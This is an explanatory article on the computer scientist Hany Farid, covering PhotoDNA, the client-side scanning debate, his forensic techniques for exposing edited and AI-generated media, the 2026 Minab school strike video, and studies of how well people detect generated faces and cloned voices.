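# Hany Farid on deepfakes, the harms of generative AI and the regulation of synthetic media

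## Who is Hany Farid, and what has he worked on?

Hany Farid is a computer scientist who helped found digital image forensics, the study of whether someone has altered a photograph or recording. Journalists, courts and governments ask him whether footage is genuine. He worked with Microsoft on PhotoDNA, the software that many large online services use to find known images of child sexual abuse. He also co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection. For about a decade he has argued publicly that technology companies could prevent much of the harm done through their services but choose not to.

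### Career

Farid earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and then spent two years at MIT studying human perception. In an interview with Magnant in *Real or Fake*, he said the idea for his research began in a library queue in those years, when he opened a copy of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*. He read that American courts would give a digital photograph the same standing as a 35mm negative, which he thought was a bad idea. Two years later, he was pasting a friend's head onto the body of the tennis player Andre Agassi and had to enlarge the head to make it fit. The software added new pixels to do this, and he realized that those pixels were evidence of the edit.

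Farid taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 to 2019. He then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Dartmouth in 2026 as Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities, according to Dartmouth's directory page *Hany Farid* (2013, updated July 2026). He wrote *Photo Forensics* (2016), a technical book, and *Fake Photos* (2019), a short book for general readers. His 2019 curriculum vitae also lists a grant of $929,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, on which he was a co-investigator. The grant dates from 2016, when the agency's media forensics programme was starting.

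Farid does much of his research with others. He worked with Micah Johnson, Eric Kee and James O'Brien on lighting, shadows and reflections, and with Shruti Agarwal on deepfakes of world leaders. He and the psychologist Sophie Nightingale have tested how well people spot fakes. He has also written about cloned voices with Sarah Barrington and Emily Cooper, and the three wrote with the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler about AI-generated voices as evidence in court.

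### What a deepfake is

A deepfake is an image, voice recording or video that AI has made or altered, often to show a real person saying or doing what they did not. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, written testimony for a US Senate committee, sorted them by how people make them. The simplest is a still image generated from nothing, such as the face of a person who does not exist. Text-to-video systems extend this to moving pictures. The other kinds impersonate someone:

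- A face swap replaces one person's face in a video, from eyebrows to chin and cheek to cheek, with another's. It can run live during a video call.
- A lip-sync deepfake keeps the original video and alters only the mouth, so that it fits a new soundtrack.
- An avatar, or puppet-master, deepfake animates a single photograph of a person with the movements and speech of someone else.
- A voice clone copies a particular person's voice. By late 2024, about 30 seconds of recorded speech was enough to make one.

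These kinds of deepfake are easy to combine. A scammer who wants to fake a celebrity's product endorsement can write a script, clone the celebrity's voice to read it, and use a lip-sync program to fit the audio to an old interview.

Most of the still images that Farid has studied were made with one of two techniques. One is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, which is meaningless at first. The discriminator, which learns from a large collection of real pictures, classifies pictures as real or generated. Whenever it correctly identifies a generated picture, the training procedure adjusts the generator so that its next picture is a little harder to detect. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated pictures from real ones. StyleGAN,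 an early and very successful GAN, produced convincing human faces, but its users had little control over what the person looked like or where the person was.

A diffusion model gives them that control. Its developers take billions of captioned images and add visual noise to each one in stages until only noise is left. The model learns to remove the noise one stage at a time. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using a text prompt to guide each step towards an image that fits the words.

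### PhotoDNA

Farid's best-known piece of engineering predates all of this and addresses child sexual abuse material (CSAM), not fakes. According to Farid, in *Protecting Children Online*, American law enforcement had nearly ended the trade in CSAM by the mid-1990s, and the internet revived it. In 2003 the US attorney general, John Ashcroft, asked the large technology firms for a remedy. Five years later they had none, and they argued that no software could decide whether a picture showed a child, whether the child was under age and whether the act was sexual.

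Farid told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that he thought they were right about that but were working on the wrong problem. He had heard Ernie Allen speak at a meeting in Washington. Allen, who then headed the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, said the center held millions of images that its staff had already confirmed as abuse, and that the same images kept circulating for decades. A program that could recognize those images again would not need to identify what they showed.

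Recognizing a picture requires a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of numbers calculated from the file. Ordinary hashes do not work for this because, as ICMEC's *PhotoDNA* explains, resizing a picture or saving it in another format gives it an entirely new hash, even when the two versions look identical. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2008 and 2009, therefore calculates its hash from what the picture looks like.

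It converts the image to grey, divides it into squares and describes the light and dark in each square with numbers, which together form the fingerprint. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives three measures that such methods use: whether a square is brighter than the average, whether it is brighter than its neighbours, and how strong the edges inside it are. Shrinking or recompressing the photograph alters almost every pixel but preserves the broad layout of light and dark, so the numbers hardly change.

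When a user uploads a picture, the service calculates its fingerprint in about two milliseconds and looks for a close match among the fingerprints of confirmed CSAM. A looser matching standard catches more edited copies but also confuses more innocent pictures with listed ones, while a stricter one misses cropped or flipped copies. Farid says the chosen standard mistakes one image for another about once in 50 billion times. Three examiners had checked every picture on the original list, which he and Microsoft restricted to sexually explicit images of children under 12 so that nobody could dispute what it contained.

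PhotoDNA's calculation does not identify what an image shows, so it cannot detect a new photograph or a newly generated image until an examiner has seen it and added it to the list. Farid conceded to Fairbrother that examiners cannot keep up. He also pointed out a partial remedy that he had not foreseen. Collectors tend to hold thousands of images, so a single match can justify a warrant to search the rest, and the search turns up new material for the list.

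NCMEC received 18.4 million reports in 2018, and Farid credits PhotoDNA with more than 95% of them. This is strong evidence that services use PhotoDNA and that it works at scale, but weaker evidence of how much abuse material they catch, because it only detects pictures that have already been listed. Farid makes a more telling comparison with AI, citing a classifier Facebook had shown off that told broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. At a billion uploads a day, a 9% error rate means 90 million mistakes daily, against one mistake in 50 days at PhotoDNA's stated rate. Classifiers have improved greatly since then, but they still have to infer what a picture shows, while PhotoDNA only checks whether it matches a known one.

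In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group that he advises, announced eGLYPH, which applies the same approach to terrorist images, video and audio, according to the group's *Tech Companies Fail to Curb Online Abuses*. Video was the technical obstacle because it runs at 24 to 30 images a second, and Farid told Scientific American in *When Hatred Goes Viral* that checking each one would take too much computing power. He later described one way round this for PhotoDNA, which is to fingerprint a few telling frames of a known video and compare them with frames sampled from each upload.

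Whether extremist material should be removed can also depend on who posts it. CSAM is illegal whoever holds it, but a beheading video may be propaganda on one account and evidence or news on another, and its fingerprint is the same on both. Farid answers that plenty of material is unambiguous and that companies should start there. He had little patience with their complaints that this was difficult, and noted in Dartmouth's *Farid to Facebook (and Others)* (2017) that the scale of the internet had never stopped them from building complex systems to target advertising.

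### Scanning the phone

PhotoDNA runs on a company's servers and requires access to the unencrypted image. End-to-end encryption blocks that access because the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. When Facebook announced that it would encrypt its messaging services this way, Farid objected that most NCMEC reports originated there.

He has proposed two ways to make fingerprinting work with encryption. One, described in a 2019 paper he wrote with Priyanka Singh, is to calculate fingerprints from encrypted data without decrypting it. The other, known as client-side scanning, is to calculate the fingerprint on the user's device before encryption. Apple announced such a plan in August 2021. An iPhone would fingerprint each photograph being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and Apple would look at an account only after about 30 matches,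 a threshold meant to keep the chance of a false alarm below one in a trillion. Farid supported the principle but thought the plan was too cautious. He told Fairbrother that the threshold was "preposterously high" and that one or two matches followed by human review would be enough. The plan also did not cover video, which made up about half of reports, and anyone could evade it by switching off iCloud.

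Security researchers objected to the principle itself. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage* that once such a system exists, its owner can use it to scan other kinds of message. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton had built a similar system themselves because they were alarmed by CSAM on encrypted services, but they called the technology dangerous, as MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System* (2021) reported. They worried that whoever controls the system's list decides what the phone searches for, and that a government could insist on adding political material. Abelson et al. argued more generally that client-side scanning creates security and privacy risks for everyone, does not reliably prevent crime because criminals can evade it, and does not rule out surveillance.

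Farid has three main replies. The first is that people already accept this kind of scanning. WhatsApp checks links on the user's phone for spam and malware, and Farid called it hypocritical of the app's head to condemn Apple's plan. The second is that PhotoDNA had run for more than ten years without the slide into censorship that critics had predicted. The third is that a lawful warrant can reach any private space offline, and he sees no reason to treat a phone differently.

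The first reply leaves out that a malware check warns the phone's owner, while a CSAM match reports the owner to someone else. The second reply is good evidence about scanning on company servers, where users have handed over their pictures, but weaker evidence about software on a device they own. The warrant argument fits least well, because a warrant names a suspect and client-side scanning examines everyone who uses the service. Farid could fairly answer that the scan reveals nothing about people with no matches, and that human examiners review a report before the police contact anyone. But Athalye trained a neural network that could turn a PhotoDNA hash back into a thumbnail-quality copy of the picture, so anyone who stores or transmits the hashes has to protect them almost as carefully as the images.

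Apple's motives are also disputed. Farid has called Apple one of the industry's most stubborn companies on this subject. Techdirt's *Professor Wrongly Blames Apple For CSAM* replied that he had no evidence that companies ignore crime for profit, and that Apple more plausibly wanted to keep the trust of its law-abiding customers. Apple postponed its scanning plan within weeks, but Farid did not change his mind. In July 2022, when two senior British intelligence technologists endorsed scanning on phones, he urged the UK government to press companies to act, according to IWF's *Encryption Vs. Privacy* (2022). Apple dropped its plan in December 2022.

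### Three studies outside forensics

Farid has also studied algorithms unrelated to faked media. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They gave short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants to people recruited online, who needed no legal training. The participants' pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well as COMPAS. The best answer to the study is by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) reproduced the result but showed that it depended partly on telling participants after each case whether they had been right, which judges can't count on. Without that feedback, the algorithms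 did better than the people. This doesn't affect the finding about the two-factor formula, which is arguably more damaging to a company selling a complicated product.

For *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Farid collected eight million of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations over 15 months and used a text classifier to identify conspiracy videos. These videos became less common after YouTube promised to curb them, then partly rebounded, and ended the period about 40% less common than at the time of the promise. The team collected the data without logging in, so it measured what YouTube recommended to an anonymous visitor, not what people watched. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), who had the browsing records of some 300,000 Americans, found little evidence that recommendations led viewers to far-right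 videos.

The third study, *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse* (2023), concerns image generators themselves. Matyas Bohacek and Farid retrained the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on faces that it had generated. The model produced badly distorted faces even when its own output was a small share of the training pictures, and further training on real photographs did not fully repair the damage. If that held generally, a web full of AI images would make the next generation of models worse. However, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their models avoided collapse when synthetic data was added to the real data instead of replacing it. They did not test a large text-to-image system like Stable Diffusion, so both results can be true.

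### Interests

Farid has a financial stake in the problem he describes. He co-founded GetReal Security in November 2022 with Ted Schlein of the investment firm Ballistic Ventures and is its chief science officer, according to the company's *A world of digital integrity*. The company was earlier called GetReal Labs, a name that its *Tom Cross Joins GetReal to Expand Security Threat Research Capabilities* uses for the research group Farid leads there. GetReal Security (2025) announced that in March 2025 it raised $17.5 million from investors including Cisco, Capital One and In-Q-Tel, which invests for US intelligence agencies, and that Farid joined its board. In April 2026 the company still cited that round as its recent funding.

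GetReal Security's first advanced service, GetReal Inspect, analyses files for signs of manipulation. The company has since added monitoring of live calls and a product that keeps checking whether the person on a call is who they claim to be, according to Pulse 2.0's *GetReal Security*. Its customers are businesses, governments and news organizations, the same groups that Farid warns about deepfakes.

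Farid has other ties to the remedies he recommends. He has advised the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, which are signed information about how a file was made and edited. He has also advised Truepic, which sells tools for verifying photographs. The Org's *Hany Farid* lists him as a board member of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent, but that entry still places him at Berkeley and may be out of date. The industry he criticizes has also paid for some of his research. His 2019 list of grants includes $1.2 million from Facebook for work on detecting tampered media, along with smaller sums from Microsoft, Adobe and Google.

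## How does he tell a fake from a real recording?

Farid looks for physical or statistical traces that forgers unknowingly leave, and he has had to find new ones each time the method of faking changed. His early tests were for photographs edited by hand. Later ones deal with generated faces, copied mannerisms and live impersonation. Some of the oldest tests still work on new fakes, but a few of the more recent ones quickly became outdated.

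### Traces of editing

When Farid enlarged his friend's head to fit Andre Agassi's body, the software calculated each new pixel from the pixels around it. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 10 and 20, the simplest way to double the width is to put their average between them, giving 10, 15, 20. If the next original pixel is 14, the row continues 17, 14. Every second pixel is then exactly the average of the pixels on either side of it. Neighbouring pixels in an untouched photograph are often similar, but they don't follow a formula at regular intervals.

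Real cases are harder because the analyst knows neither the formula nor which pixels the software added. In *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection*, Farid described a program that works out both together. It guesses the formula, estimates how likely each pixel is to fit it, uses the pixels most likely to fit to improve the formula, and repeats. If the head fits the formula and the body does not, someone resized the head separately. If the whole picture fits, its owner may only have resized it for a website.

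Cameras and file formats leave traces in a photograph. Most cameras record only red, green or blue at each pixel and calculate the other two colours from nearby pixels, which produces a regular pattern across the whole photograph. A patch without that pattern may have come from elsewhere. Saving a JPEG a second time leaves gaps or spikes in its statistics, but Farid pointed out that someone can do this by accident after viewing a picture.

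He also built a tool to find cloning, in which a forger copies one part of a picture over another. It cuts the picture into small blocks, sorts them so that similar blocks end up together, and looks for many matching pairs that are the same distance and direction apart. According to PBS's *Profile* (2008), the tool confirmed that a photographer had duplicated existing smoke to add more to a Reuters picture of Lebanon after an Israeli strike.

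Heavy compression can erase these small patterns, and a fully AI-generated picture has no pasted part to find. For such pictures, Farid relies more on the geometry of the scene.

### Light, shadow and perspective

During the 2004 US presidential campaign, a photograph circulated that combined two pictures to show John Kerry sharing a stage with the actress Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War. Farid told PBS that the light on Kerry and Fonda came from directions up to 30 degrees apart, a difference viewers could not see but his software could measure. Longreads, summarizing a 2026 profile of him in *Science*, said this forgery led him to turn to physics. In the PBS programme, he instead credited a 2005 tabloid composite of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, in which the light came from opposite sides.

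The software estimates the direction of the light from shading, since a matte surface is brightest where it faces the light. In the simplest version, the surface's brightness is the strength of the light multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the surface faces, plus a constant for the general light in the scene. A single photograph rarely shows which way a surface faces, except along the outline of a cheek or shoulder, where it faces directly outward from the edge. The software measures brightness at many points along the outline and finds the light direction that best fits those measurements. If the directions for two people standing together are very different, the people probably came from different photographs.

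When one light dominates a scene, an analyst can test the shadows with little more than a ruler. The analyst draws a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it, such as the corner of a box, and extends it. Light travels in straight lines, so every such line must pass through the place where the light source would appear in the picture, even if that is far outside the frame. When the sun is behind the photographer, the lines meet below the scene instead of above it.

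Perspective works in a similar way. A camera shrinks objects in proportion to their distance, so the rails of a straight railway line look ten times closer together at 100 metres than at 10. This makes parallel lines converge on a single vanishing point. If a kitchen counter runs parallel to the floor tiles, its edges must converge on the same point as the lines between the tiles. Lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are also parallel in the room, so they must meet at one point in the picture.

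Text-to-image models do not explicitly build a three-dimensional scene, and Farid wanted to know whether their pictures obeyed these rules. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, gave OpenAI's DALL·E 2 three kinds of scene and examined 25 pictures of each:

- In the kitchens, the floor tiles converged correctly, but the counter tops pointed somewhere else. This happened in all 25.
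- Cubes on a sunny pavement had convincing shadows, yet in none of the 25 pictures did the shadows fit a single light.
- A toy dinosaur's reflection in a mirror was obviously wrong in all but three pictures.

Lighting gave a less clear result. In *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), Farid compared 50 generated pictures of a concrete sphere with 50 photographs and found that the typical lighting was similar, with an R² of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). He then generated ten pictures with several spheres in each. The lighting on spheres in the same picture should match, but the agreement was weaker, with R² between 0.54 and 0.69.

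These were small tests of one model that is now more than four years old, and Farid warned at the time that larger models might learn perspective fully. Video models had not done so by March 2026. OPB's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) noted that many AI videos of missile and rocket attacks contained errors in physics. An impossible shadow is therefore still strong evidence of a fake, but a correct shadow is weaker evidence of a real recording than it was in 2022, because more fakes now have correct shadows.

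### Habits of movement

A face swap or lip-sync deepfake starts from real footage, so its shadows and perspective may be correct. Shruti Agarwal, Farid and colleagues looked instead at how the person moves. Barack Obama, for example, tended to tilt his head up when he smiled and down when he frowned, and an impersonator driving a deepfake of him probably would not. Farid and Agarwal called such a habit a "soft biometric", and CNN reported in 2019 that they were searching hours of authentic YouTube video for more such habits.

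In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), the team modelled the expressions and movements of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They expected each person's to be "distinct (but probably not unique)". They also chose fairly coarse measurements, which still work when someone compresses or resizes a video to hide the evidence.

*Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) gives the fullest account of how such a model works. In March 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a crude deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. Boháček and Farid collected 506 minutes of genuine footage of him and cut it into ten-second clips. In each clip their software tracked 20 features of the face and head, such as raised eyebrows, the width of the mouth and the tilt of the head. It also tracked the horizontal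 and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, which added 12 features.

The model measures how strongly each of the 32 features rises and falls with each of the others, which gives 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 correlations per clip. A classifier then learns the range of values found in real Zelenskyy clips and flags anything outside it. The classifier needs no examples of fakes, so its designers don't have to know which program a forger will use.

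| Detector | Real Zelenskyy clips accepted | Lip-sync deepfake clips caught | Clips of a deepfake found online caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head only | 94.7% | 17.4% | 83.9% |
| Arms only | 95.0% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Face, head and arms | 97.1% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Best general detector from a 2019–2020 contest | 93.5% | 13.3% | 1.7% |

Combining face and arms helps a great deal. Zelenskyy's nods go with his hand movements, and a lip-sync deepfake that puts new words in an old video can disturb the link between speech and gesture even if neither the face nor the arms look odd alone. But the fakes amounted to about two minutes of commissioned lip-sync video and one minute of the deepfake from the internet. Neighbouring clips also overlapped by five seconds, and Boháček and Farid divided them at random between training and testing, so many test clips shared footage with training clips.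 This probably inflates the 97.1%.

The method also needs hours of footage of each person, so it suits presidents better than private citizens, and people move differently in a speech than in an armchair interview. Boháček and Farid expected the combined signal to last "at least a few years" because generators were poor at hands. That advantage is shrinking, as Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, list full-body synthesis among current techniques and note that developers can tune a model on one person to reproduce that person's movements more convincingly.

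### Lips and profile photos

In a 2020 paper, *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid, Ohad Fried and Maneesh Agrawala found a cue that doesn't require a model of the speaker. Nobody can pronounce M, B or P normally without closing their lips. The analyst transcribes the soundtrack, finds the moments when these sounds occur and checks whether the mouth is shut in the matching frames. Lip-sync programs of the time often left the mouth slightly open.

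The cue is easy to explain to a jury, but it applies only when the speaker's mouth is visible. It also relies on an error that developers of lip-sync software try to remove, so a mouth that closes on every B is poor evidence that a new video is real.

The work on profile photos had a similar weakness. *Exposing GAN-Generated Profile Photos from Compact Embeddings* (2023), which Farid wrote with Shivansh Mundra and colleagues at LinkedIn, relies on the fact that StyleGAN puts the eyes in nearly the same position in every face. Averaging hundreds of its pictures therefore gives a recognizable face, whereas the same number of real profile photos average to a blur. The detector caught 99.6% of StyleGAN faces and wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs. Diffusion models can place a face anywhere and at any angle, so a forger can avoid this regularity by using one.

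General-purpose detectors, which learn from large collections of real and fake examples, have the same trouble with unfamiliar fakes. In the 2019–2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2,116 teams competed for a million dollars. The winning detector was right about only 65% of unseen videos, when guessing would have scored 50%. More recent detectors also do poorly on unfamiliar fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on the internet in 2024. A standard measure of accuracy was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Gazis and colleagues call detecting fakes from unfamiliar generators the field's central open challenge.

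### The Tomahawk video

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a girls' primary school in Minab, next to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards. President Trump told reporters on March 7 that Iran had done it. The next day a seven-second video, first published by the Iranian news agency Mehr, began to circulate. It showed a missile coming down beside the school. The Washington Post asked Farid and Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, whether the video was genuine.

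Farid plotted the missile's position from frame to frame and found that it flew in a straight line, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Video appears to show U.S. Tomahawk hit naval base near Iranian school* (2026). This is hard to fake because the camera was moving, so a missile on a straight course would not cross the raw picture in a straight line. A forger adding one would have to shift it in every frame to cancel the camera's movement exactly. Film-effects software can do this, so a straight path is good evidence against a hasty fake but does not prove the video is real.

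Lyu found no signs of AI generation in the video. The Post's reporters matched a clinic's gate and sign and a small tower in the compound to satellite and map images, and worked out that the video was filmed less than a quarter of a mile south of the school. OPB said that AI videos of the war typically lacked details of a specific place unless it was a famous one. Farid and Lyu both concluded that the video did not appear to be manipulated or fabricated.

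Their conclusion did not settle who had bombed the school. Eight munitions experts, not Farid, identified the missile as an apparent Tomahawk, and the United States was the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks. The video probably shows a hit on the naval compound rather than the school, so the case for American responsibility rested partly on satellite images and the pattern of strikes. In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported that Trump had responded by calling the Tomahawk "very generic" and saying it was sold to other countries.

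By July Trump was suggesting that images of the destruction were AI-generated, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026). The research group Forensic Architecture and Sky News had by then analysed the attack and also identified a Tomahawk in a second wave of strikes. Detection had become part of the propaganda by March, when *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discussed an image that purported to be a heatmap analysis of a photograph from Iran. Such a heatmap looks like forensic work to most readers, who have no way to check it. Farid's result is easier to defend because another analyst can plot the same missile.

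### Live calls and false alarms

Farid's company, GetReal, began monitoring video calls live after impersonators started joining them. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid said its software now analyses sound and pictures during Teams, Zoom and WebEx calls "with very high fidelity". He gave no error rates, and he has a financial interest in the claim.

Farid expects detectors to become good at catching fakes in live streams before they do in recorded files, which he called almost paradoxical. Someone faking a recording can work on it all day and release only the best version. On a live call, the software has to produce each frame immediately, and the impersonator can't take back a bad one. The detector can wait five seconds and examine well over a hundred frames before deciding. The argument is sound for now, but part of the forger's disadvantage is limited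 computing speed, which keeps improving.

False positives, or real callers flagged as fake, may be a greater obstacle. Farid compares them to car alarms, which people ignore because they go off so often. Suppose a company receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real calls. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 999 real calls, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

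Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be correct. Catching every fake while keeping the 1% rate would barely help. The result also depends on who uses the detector. If a newsroom checks 200 suspicious videos and half are fake, the original detector raises about 96 alarms, of which 95 are correct. The same tool can be very useful to an investigator but a nuisance when it runs on every office call, unless an alarm leads only to a quick second check, such as hanging up and calling the person back.

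Farid also wants a detector's results to be explainable. He told Scientific American that when he testifies, he names the artifact he looked for and shows where he found it, rather than saying that a computer called something fake. GetReal's researchers look for traces that several generators share and that remain after a file is recompressed or resized. If they succeed, their tools should stay useful longer than the StyleGAN detector did.

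### The arms race

Farid never expected to stop forgery. In 2008 he told PBS that the aim was to make it harder. He predicted that the average forger, whom he described as a fourteen-year-old in an Ohio bedroom, would fail to beat the detectors, though he himself would always be able to. Generative AI has undermined that prediction by giving amateurs much of an expert's skill.

By July 2026, Farid was saying that he no longer trusted his own eyes and that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The second admission is more serious because he had argued for years that people are bad at noticing wrong shadows and reflections, and his methods were meant to make up for that.

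He still trusts slow analysis. In the *Science* profile that Longreads summarized, he was enthusiastic about shadows, lighting and three-dimensional reconstruction, and he asked whether the scene in the Iranian video fitted the physics of the real world, as he had with the Kerry photograph. This work takes time and requires footage with something to measure. A blurred clip of a face against a blank wall may have no shadow or vanishing point.

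Slow analysis also can't keep up with a viral post. Farid told Scientific American, when discussing the removal of intimate images, that on the internet "everything happens in the first 90 seconds". The Post published its verification of the Tomahawk video about a day after the footage appeared, which was fast for work that involved two forensic experts, eight munitions specialists and a comparison with satellite images.

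## Whom do fakes deceive, and what harm do they do?

Most people who come across a deepfake have no forensic software and only a few seconds to judge it. In experiments by Farid and others, participants often did little better than guessing when they judged whether portraits and voices were real. How much harm follows is less certain. Fraudsters have stolen large sums with deepfakes, but researchers have found little sign that fakes change election results.

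### Faces

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Farid published three experiments on portraits made with StyleGAN2. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, 315 people each sorted 128 faces into real and generated ones and were right 48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, were right only 59% of the time. A further 223 people rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy on average than the real ones.

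That difference is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale (4.82 versus 4.48, according to Scientific American). The participants had nothing at stake, so their ratings don't show that anyone would lend money to a generated face. The researchers had also removed pictures with obvious defects beforehand. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of screening in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, arguing that a deceiver would do the same. The screening makes the experiment a fair test of a carefully chosen profile photo, but not of a typical generated picture. Even after it, participants easily recognized some of the fakes.

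Alexis McGuire, Nightingale, Farid and colleagues have since tested faces from a diffusion model. In Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 people judged 96 faces and were right 58.4% of the time. The participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the older GAN faces, as Farid had guessed in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*. Yet a separate group trusted the diffusion faces most, rating them 4.70 on average, against 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.03 for real ones.

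Resemblance to the average human face explains at most part of the extra trust that generated faces receive. The popular explanation is that people find average faces familiar and therefore trustworthy. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this on 1,200 faces by measuring how far 478 points on each one lay from the average real face of the same sex and race. The generated faces were more average than the real ones, but the more average ones were no harder to recognize as fake. When the faces were divided by source, sex and race, trust rose with averageness in 10 of the 24 groups, fell in one and showed no clear change in the rest.

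Some earlier researchers had reported that people judge GAN faces to be real more often than real photographs. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, a study whose plan they had registered before running it. They showed 172 people 40 faces, half of them generated by a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real, and were right 65.5% of the time overall.

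This weakens the claim that generated faces in general are indistinguishable from real ones, but the diffusion faces in both studies came from one program, Adobe Firefly, and results may differ for others. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, reported that people could not tell generated images from real photographs even when they knew the person shown.

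### Voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) copied the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. They ran two experiments with 604 listeners in all.

In one study, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person".

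| The two clips | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| One real speaker, twice | 100% |
| A real speaker and that speaker's clone | 83% |
| Two real speakers with similar voices | 11% |

The last row rules out the possibility that listeners were simply answering "same" to everything. In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. They recognized 61% of the clones, but they also mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes. Ivory and colleagues later recorded only 54% accuracy with voices, and their listeners' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

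The clips in Barrington's study were short, averaging about five seconds, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. A mother may be much more familiar with her daughter's voice. But Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, and someone who has just heard that her daughter is in danger probably isn't.

### What viewers can do

People often ask Farid what an ordinary person can do to tell real from fake. He told the Senate in November 2024 that he always answers "nothing", because visible mistakes such as seven fingers or mismatched earrings will soon disappear. He also said, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript US Senate Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Consumers*, that advice to look at the hands gives people a "false sense of security". He would rather teach them to be careful online.

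In 2025 he nevertheless gave a TED talk called *How to Spot Fake AI Photos*. The talk is mostly consistent with his testimony. He told the senators that a person scrolling through a phone can't rely on a quick look, and the patterns he demonstrated in the talk, in image noise, vanishing points and shadows, take an analyst time and suitable tools to measure. But the talk's title still suggests that ordinary viewers can detect fakes better than his testimony indicates.

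"Nothing" also overstates his own evidence. Training helped people a little with faces, and Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, although the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. They cite another study in which people recognized fake political speeches at least 80% of the time. Farid's practical advice still holds, because someone who is right about two faces in three is wrong too often to rely on their own judgment.

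### Elections

Some fakes do harm without deceiving anyone. When Scientific American asked Farid to name the biggest harms, he began with sexual images made without consent, which can humiliate the person shown even if every viewer knows they are fake. Political fakes usually do harm only if people believe them.

Farid told the Senate that deepfakes would probably accelerate disinformation. To show how bad disinformation already was, he noted that by May 2020, 28% of Americans believed Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 vaccination to implant tracking microchips, and that 17% believed the QAnon conspiracy theory. These examples partly undercut his prediction, because both stories spread without deepfakes, so a lack of convincing pictures can't have held them back much.

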